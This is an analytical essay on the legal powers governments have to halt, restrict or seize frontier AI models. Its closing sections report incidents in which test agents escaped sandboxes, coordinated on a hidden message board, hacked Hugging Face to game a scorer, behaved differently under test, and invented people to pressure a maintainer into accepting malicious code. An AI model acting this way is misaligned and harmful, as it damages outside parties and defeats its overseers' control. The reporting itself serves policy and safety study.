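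Courts have recently read IEEPA narrowly in tariff cases. The Court of International Trade held that it did not authorise Trump's worldwide tariffs, as recounted in a *Complaint* (2026) against his later tariffs. The Supreme Court agreed in February 2026. A ban is different from a tariff because the Act expressly lets the president prohibit transactions.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) may be the existing American law most likely to apply to a training run. Foreign investors or lenders could provide the foreign interest in property that the law requires, and a foreign state trying to steal the weights could provide the required threat from abroad. If officials instead feared that an American company would lose control of its own model, the law would fit badly because the danger would come from inside the country.

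### Code, answers and free speech

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to publish encryption software abroad or online. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, sued for the right to publish a program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him in *Bernstein v. United States*. The panel held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and it called the licensing scheme a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before publication. It also held that officials had too much discretion over licences, and that applicants had no firm deadline for a decision and no prompt route to a court.

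The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never produced a judgment, so lawyers can borrow Bernstein's arguments but cannot rely on the opinion as precedent. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but allowed the government to restrict code because of what it does when run.

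The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* still reflects the old dispute. A printed book of encryption source code is outside the rules, while the same code on a disk can still be subject to them. Published software is also generally exempt, so Commerce has little left to license once an open-weight model is published. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might also have claimed this exemption because Fable 5 was so widely available. That seems doubtful, since Anthropic never published the weights.

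Like the licensing scheme in Bernstein's case, Lutnick's letter stated no standard, set no end date and left very little room for judicial review. It is less clear whose speech the letter restricted. Bernstein wanted to publish his own work, but nobody at Anthropic reads a model's answers before they go out. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined at that early stage to hold that a language model's output is speech. American users may have a stronger claim than the developer, because courts recognise a right to receive information. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights.

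If the answers do count as speech, the next question is whether the government is restricting them for their content. In the sanctions case, the plaintiffs argued in a brief published by the ACLU (2025) that a ban on "services" restricts speech according to its purpose, so the government must use the least restrictive means available. The government called the ban a content-neutral and incidental burden. Courts would probably be more willing to allow a halt ordered because a model can break into a bank than one ordered because it explains how to, since only the second looks like a restriction on content. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing a sale of TikTok after applying, at most, the more lenient test for content-neutral rules.

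The free-speech objection is stronger against a ban on publishing a model's weights than against a ban on selling its answers. It is weakest against an order to stop training, because at that stage the company is adjusting the weights and nobody is communicating anything yet.

### Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". A request for withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026.

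A provider that does not comply with the Commission's request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the company and make any commitments the company offers legally binding. It must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, though it can skip this wait in urgent cases. The company can challenge the measure in the EU's courts, but the measure stays in force unless a judge suspends it. Anthropic had no comparable right to reasons or a hearing in June.

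The power does not cover training before release. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also excludes models that a company uses only internally, provided they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer planning to sell in Europe must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the computing threshold for systemic risk, which the developer may learn before training ends. The Commission could then know about a dangerous run but have no power to stop it. A withdrawal also applies only in the EU, so the company could keep selling the model elsewhere.

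### American states, the United Kingdom and China

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. The largest developers must publish their safety procedures, report serious incidents and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in internal use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the Act gives no official the power to order a halt. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, including its training. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version of its RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, relies on disclosure, incident reports and fines instead.

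The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute, and its AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' consent. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block or undo the purchase of an AI company or its assets, but only when someone is acquiring control. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare or security, the government can make regulations that prohibit "specified activities", which could include a training run in a British data centre. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, they lapse after 30 days, and courts can review them. The government did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so it would presumably use them to stop an AI project only if the threat were very serious.

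China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI apply to services offered to the public on the mainland. Regulators can order a provider to correct a violation and, if it refuses or the case is serious, to suspend the service. The Measures do not cover organisations that develop models without offering them to the public. The 2015 National Security Law is broader. Article 59 establishes security reviews for key technologies and other major activities that may affect national security, which could include training.

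### Which powers reach training

| Power | Trigger | What it can order | Speed and appeal | Private training run before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | A security risk from exports or foreign access | A licence requirement | Same day; appeal within the department, very limited court review | Can exclude foreign staff from the weights; cannot stop the run |
| US emergency economic powers | A declared emergency over a threat mainly from abroad | A ban on dealings involving a foreign interest | Same day; court review, usually deferential | Possibly; untested |
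| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Breach of the Act or a systemic risk | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Normally at least ten working days' notice; EU courts | No |
| California and New York laws | Failure to publish or report | Fines | A lawsuit by the attorney general | No |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | An emergency threatening serious damage | A ban on specified activities | Immediate; Parliament within seven days, and the courts | Yes, on British soil; untested |
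| China's generative AI rules | A violation by a public service | Correction or suspension | Set by the regulator; administrative appeal and courts | No |
| China's National Security Law | A possible effect on national security | A security review and measures that follow from it | No fixed timetable; little prospect of a successful appeal | Probably |

None of these powers was written to stop a dangerous training run or internal deployment. The ones that might do so are general emergency or security powers, which a government would have to stretch. Commerce could bar Anthropic's foreign employees from using an unreleased model, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the company's American staff could keep using it.

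If an American company has only American staff, uses chips in an American data centre and takes no foreign money for the project, the Commerce Department has nothing to license under export law until the model or its answers go to a foreigner. The Defense Production Act, which gives the president influence over what companies produce, might give the federal government another way to stop a model or a training run, though it too was written for other purposes.

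## Legal powers to take over a company's AI work

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that arms factories could get steel and machine tools ahead of civilian customers. The Act gives the president considerable power over what companies make and whom they supply first, but it no longer lets him take their property. Title II of the original Act allowed him to requisition equipment, materials and facilities if the need was immediate and he had run out of other ways to meet it, and the government had to pay for what it took. Congress let that title lapse on 30 June 1953 and has never restored it.

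### Priority orders

Under section 101 of the Defense Production Act, the president can require a company to accept a defense order and fill it before its other orders, if it is able to. The government pays for the goods. Most of these orders are for routine military supplies, but Courthouse News reports that Trump and Biden both used the Act to get more medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that Biden used it again during the 2022 baby-formula shortage. The fine for wilfully refusing an order is at most $10,000, a negligible sum for an AI developer. But the individuals responsible also risk up to a year in prison, and the government can ask a court to order compliance.

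Section 101 also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. The Commerce Department's rules include directives that order a company to stop making an item or stop using a facility, and their wording could cover a data centre in the middle of a training run. But Congress wrote this power to move scarce goods towards defense. An official who used it to idle chips because a model is dangerous would be using it for a different purpose, though he could reply that the Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, but in April 2020 the government used it to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country. A court would probably accept an order diverting chips to military work more readily than one switching them off, even though either would end the training run.

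### Weights, contract terms and retraining

A priority order's power to compel an AI company depends largely on how close the demand is to what the company already sells. Access to a running model is the easy case, because AI companies routinely sell it.

Model weights are harder to obtain under the Defense Production Act. The Act covers "materials", including products and some technical information, so weights may qualify. But the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. The developer of a closed model could argue that either exception applies to its weights.

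The government has a good answer in Anthropic's case. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Anthropic supplies Claude Gov, a version of its model Claude, to the Pentagon or its contractors. Once they have installed it, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. A copy of the weights must therefore already be running on machines outside the company's control, and a second copy on the same terms would hardly be a new product. This argument doesn't apply to an unreleased model that Anthropic uses only internally. Commerce could also rewrite its rules, since the Act itself requires only that the company be capable of filling the order.

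The government might instead want the same model with fewer restrictions. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein 2026, in Lawfare) separates two versions of this demand. The first legal question, according to Rozenshtein, is whether the Act can compel a company to provide a product it doesn't currently make. In the milder version, Anthropic supplies Claude as it is but drops the contract terms that limit its use. Officials can argue that this is the same product on different terms, and Anthropic can respond that it has never offered an unrestricted Claude. In the stronger version, Anthropic has to retrain Claude to remove the refusals from the weights, which looks much more like making a new product than changing the contract does.

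The Act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology, which gives the government some support. But judges now expect clear wording from Congress before they read a power of great economic or political importance into an old statute. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* quotes Joel Dodge, a lawyer, who says that no president has used the Act to make a company produce something it considers unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. This lack of precedent isn't decisive, since few suppliers can have refused a defense order on those grounds. Courts would probably uphold an order for existing access and would probably reject an order to retrain. They could uphold or reject an order to drop contract limits.

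### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

These questions arose from an agreement worth up to $200 million that the Pentagon awarded Anthropic in July 2025. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The usage policy for military work allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

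In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei wrote to officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

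The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should have no veto. WFMD reported that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two prohibitions would have made little practical difference to it. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations, raised a more practical objection. He said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An officer in the middle of an operation can't reasonably wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control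 over lawful uses of a critical tool creates uncertainty for the people relying on it.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If he refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, objected the next day. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Warren says Congress did not pass the Act as a tool "to extort American companies".

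Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, although Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

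Anthropic sued over the designation in two courts because Hegseth had formally based it on two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

### Two courts, one set of facts

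In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, had given it no chance to respond before acting, and had no basis for treating it as an adversary. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. In it, he warned of hidden backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during combat. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government later conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

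Lin also thought it inconsistent to threaten to declare a company essential to national security and then call it a danger. I think she slightly overstates the contradiction, since a government can need a product and distrust its makers. But her other evidence, especially the email, is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion under the second statute on 25 September by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's design and operation, in the ordinary sense of the word, by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive didn't matter. The majority also held that Anthropic was excluded for refusing a contract term, not for its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C.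 Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority agreed that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures, but considered the error harmless. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) names two pieces of evidence the majority relied on: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms. Lin's findings make both look weaker. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

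The Pentagon worries more generally that a model may refuse at a bad moment, which is a real risk with any supplier's model. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, cited trust and a "very real prospect of new red lines" to explain why the government had excluded only Anthropic, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

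Both rulings stand for now because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts, while Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the decision could discourage developers from building in safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings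 that favoured the executive since 2018.

Neither court decided whether the Defense Production Act could have forced Anthropic to comply. An exclusion can pressure a company that wants government business, but it doesn't give the Pentagon an unrestricted model.

### Truman and the steel mills

A president who found the statutes too weak might order officials to take the weights anyway. The leading case on such orders is *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and a national steel strike hours away, Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, 6 to 3.

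Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that a president's power to seize property must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorised Truman's seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes. The Defense Production Act's requisition power was still in force in 1952, but the government had not used it, calling its procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. After the ruling, the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

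Courts now rely less on Black's opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. When the president acts with Congress's express or implied authorization, his power is at its greatest.
2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
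3. When he acts against Congress's express or implied will, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot limit.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category.

### Seizing an AI laboratory

No statute authorizes a president to have federal agents take custody of every copy of a laboratory's weights and to order its managers to keep working under an official. If a president did this, the company would argue that the order fell into Justice Jackson's third category, action against the will of Congress, because Congress ended the general requisition power in 1953 and attached conditions to the seizure powers it kept. The government would argue for the second category, in which Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, because the expiry of a Korean War power is little evidence of what Congress wants for AI. The company's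 argument seems stronger, particularly since Truman lost the steel seizure case during a war.

The length of the seizure would also matter. Justice Tom Clark voted against Truman because Truman had ignored procedures that Congress had provided, but Clark thought a president could act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had provided none. If a model were breaking into power stations, a president could make a much better case for holding its weights for two days than for running the company for a year.

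An old statute might move the case into the first category. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in force, lets the president place compulsory orders for articles that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. If a company refuses to fill such an order, he can take possession of its plant and operate it. Claude Gov is at least a product for national security users, but the law refers to "articles or materials" and to a "plant, mine, or other facility", terms that fit awkwardly with software that a company trains in someone else's data centre. The emergency economic powers law is even less useful, because it allows outright confiscation only of certain foreign property in connection with hostilities or an attack.

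If Congress passed a law allowing the takeover of a dangerous AI project, a seizure under it would clearly belong in the first category. The lawsuit would then be about whether officials had made the findings the law required and given the company a fair hearing, and how much the government owed the company.

A statute doesn't end the argument over a seizure, as the Montgomery Ward case illustrates. Montgomery Ward, a Chicago retailer and mail-order company, refused to follow a War Labor Board order to extend a union contract. In April 1944 Franklin Roosevelt had the government seize its Chicago facilities, and soldiers carried the chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his office. Roosevelt ordered a second, larger seizure in December. Unlike Truman, he could cite a statute, the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, which allowed the government to seize facilities for producing things the war effort required.

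Montgomery Ward sold goods but mostly didn't make them, so a district judge ruled in January 1945 that the Act did not apply. An appeals court reversed him that June, reading "production" broadly enough to include distribution. The government returned the property before the Supreme Court could hear the case, and the Court set aside the appeals ruling because the case was moot. A modern judge might interpret "plant" just as broadly to include an AI model's weights, but the government couldn't cite the appeals ruling as binding precedent.

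### What the state would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". It rarely prevents a seizure that a statute authorizes, because the owner loses the property first and sues for compensation afterwards.

Whether the government owes a company compensation depends on how it intervenes. The government seized a coal mine in 1943 to avert a strike, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Pewee Coal* that it had to cover losses from its own operation of the mine. But when wartime officials ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go elsewhere, the Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* that the government owed nothing because it had not taken possession of the mines. The Court also denied compensation for oil depots in Manila that the US Army had destroyed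 to keep them from the Japanese.

These cases suggest that the government would have to pay for taking over an AI laboratory, but perhaps not for halting its model or for destroying the weights to keep them from an enemy. A severe enough halt might count as a taking. To decide, courts look at the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. The company would have a weak claim if the halt was temporary and responded to a specific danger.

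Compensation normally means the market value of what the owner lost, regardless of what the government gained. Frontier weights have no open market, so their value would have to be estimated in some other way. The cost of the training run leaves out the failed experiments that made it possible. Future revenue is hard to predict because a competitor could release something better within months. Investors' valuations cover the whole company, including models that don't exist yet. If officials only copied the weights, the company would still have the originals, so its loss would depend on whether the copy leaked or the government used it to compete.

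In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that disclosing them can be a taking, for which the government owes compensation. But Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted to regulators when the law already allowed them to disclose it. Congress could therefore reduce what the government owes by making disclosure a condition of selling a model, as long as it does so before the company decides to sell.

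### Equity stakes and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The government can also gain influence over a company by taking shares in it. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which came from grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. By contrast, the single "golden share" in U.S. Steel that the government obtained in June 2025 gives the president a veto over decisions such as closing certain plants or moving the headquarters.

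An AI company could agree to either arrangement. Altman's idea of giving the public 5 percent of the leading companies resembles the Intel deal, but a golden share with a veto over releases would be more useful against dangerous models. Getting the company to agree would be difficult. The government had leverage over Intel, which had grants to lose, and over U.S. Steel's buyer, which needed the president's approval for the sale. It could offer an AI company loans or purchase commitments under Title III of the Defense Production Act, but a company that can raise money privately may not want them. Forcing the company to hand over shares would take a new law, which it would probably challenge under the Takings Clause.

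In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The programme would also develop "proposed options" for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. It would not itself nationalize anything or authorize a president to do so.

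The bill's powers over information would have a more immediate effect. Developers would have to give the Energy Secretary their code, training data and weights on request. They could not release a model unless they complied, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The ban on release would apply only when a model left the developer's custody, so it would not stop a company from using the model internally. The company would still have to take part in the programme, and would be fined if it refused. Because developers would know about the disclosure duty in advance, the Monsanto ruling might also limit their claims for compensation, at least for weights they handed over after the law took effect.

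LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action on the bill since it was introduced and referred to committee on the same day. The bill will expire with the current Congress in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it became law, it could make a unilateral takeover harder to defend. Congress would have asked for proposals on nationalization and kept the decision for itself, so a president who seized a laboratory before Congress decided would risk falling into Jackson's third category.

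## How much evidence of danger justifies a halt

A government with the legal power to halt a model still has to decide when to use it. If it waits for certainty, the harm may come first, and if it halts every model that might conceivably be dangerous, it halts all of them. One way to choose is to compare the harm a halt would probably prevent with what the halt would cost:

**Halt if p × e × L is greater than C.**

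- **p** is the probability that the danger is real. It has to refer to a particular danger over a particular period, such as attackers using this model to shut down a power grid within a year.
- **L** is the loss if the danger is real and nobody halts the model.
- **e** is the share of that loss that the halt would prevent. It depends on what a halt leaves running, and it can shrink fast: AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found an open-weight model about as good at narrow hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier.
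- **C** is the cost of halting, including the flaws that defenders fail to find while the model is off.

As an illustration, suppose the probability of disaster (p) is 2 percent, the disaster would cause $500 billion in losses (L), and the halt would cost $2 billion (C). If the halt would remove 30 percent of the expected loss (e = 0.3), it prevents an average of $3 billion in losses and is justified. If e is 0.1, it prevents $1 billion and is not. To justify the halt, p must exceed about 1.3 percent when e is 0.3, and 4 percent when e is 0.1. A regulator can therefore estimate the danger correctly and still order a halt that costs more than it saves, if it overestimates e.

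### What a short suspension for testing is worth

Officials may also be able to suspend the model briefly and test it. Suppose the test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones. If 20 out of 1,000 models are dangerous (p = 2 percent), the test flags 18 of them and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. So 18 of the 116 flagged models are dangerous, or about 15.5 percent. Of the 884 that pass, two are dangerous, or about 0.23 percent.

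With e at 0.1, the result changes the decision:

| Test result | How often | p afterwards | Average loss a halt would prevent | Worth $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 11.6% | 15.5% | $7.8 billion | Yes |
| No alarm | 88.4% | 0.23% | $0.1 billion | No |

After an alarm, a halt gains $5.8 billion on average, and alarms occur 11.6 percent of the time, so the test is worth about $0.67 billion. A suspension that costs less than this pays, even though an open-ended halt doesn't. (With e at 0.3 the halt pays without a test, but testing first is still about $1.5 billion better, before the cost of the suspension.)

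This assumes that no harm occurs during the test. The assumption fails if thieves already have the weights, or if the danger comes from internal use and the suspension covers only customer access.

The test is informative because an alarm is nine times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. Regulators don't have a ratio like that for the evidence they get, so they have to judge roughly how much each piece should change p.

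### Developers' danger thresholds

Some developers define in advance what would make a model dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with "Critical" capability also requires such safeguards during development.

A model is Critical in cyber if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was Critical. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was.

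OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found and used two unreported flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, during a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, also found a large improvement over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge at the top difficulty level. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, Critical as well, and it still solved none of the 15 hardest challenges in Irregular's tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

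A Critical rating is strong evidence of skill because it brings OpenAI delays and annoyed customers, although a company also gains something from advertising how powerful its product is. But an attacker still has to get past the model's safeguards and then the victim's defences. If officials already thought there was a 50 percent chance that Astra had the skill, becoming certain would only double p, from 2 to 4 percent in the example. That is the break-even point when e is 0.1.

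OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep trying until a request gets through, but OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model. A government that automatically halted any project labeled "Critical" would be using the label for a purpose OpenAI never intended, and would give every developer a reason to stop applying it.

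### Government test results

AISI runs its own tests rather than relying on developers' labels. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models had to gain administrative control of the research department's systems, and AISI had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

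The result leaves little doubt that the newer models are much better at hacking. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists three reasons it is weaker evidence about real attacks: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a router error let the models reach internal services they should have had to break into first. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports. But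 AISI considers the result a minimum, since better tools or a human helper could take the models further.

Reassuring results are harder to use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to engage with the tasks. In December 2025 the UK government had announced that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

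Seven months later some did. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise it ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents (models working by themselves with software tools) took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

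AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Some of its instructions also wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the rules, but agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI found no real-world harm and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

The December finding concerned older models, so it may have been correct. A clean result for one model is weak evidence about the next, so regulators can't assume that p is low for a new release because it was low for an earlier one.

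Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better during tests, the tests miss more dangers. If the test in the example caught only half of real dangers, a pass would leave p at 1.1 percent instead of 0.23 percent, and the test's value would fall to about $0.28 billion.

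### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent was given a known flaw in a program and had to use it to retrieve secret data, the "flag". OpenAI had left out the filters that protect its commercial models because it wanted to measure the agents' full ability. It kept the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments without open internet access, but let them install software from an internal server called Artifactory.

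There had been warnings. According to OpenAI, on 8 May an agent with an impossible task tried to get online through Artifactory. Four days later another left a note on the server asking any other agent for a missing file. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this around then. On 26 June agents gave themselves administrator rights on the server. A monitoring alert the next day led staff to the ExploitGym run responsible, and the people on call advised them that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

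By 8 July agents had found another flaw and were online again. They had also built a new message board out of folder names on the server. On 10 July one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's systems, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several of its computer clusters. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, after a separate alert. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

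OpenAI then invited outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed the automatic scorer would read their records to see how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to fool.

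The agents continued the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That makes deliberate destruction look less likely, but agents can do a lot of damage while pursuing a test score.

The attack proves that these models could break out and hack a real company without anyone telling them to. If OpenAI ran the same models again under the same conditions, p would be high. The attack is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 700 attackers don't count as 700 separate cases, because they found one another through a shared message board. OpenAI also believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its commercial models would have prevented the attack, but the researchers' remit did not include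 checking OpenAI's account.

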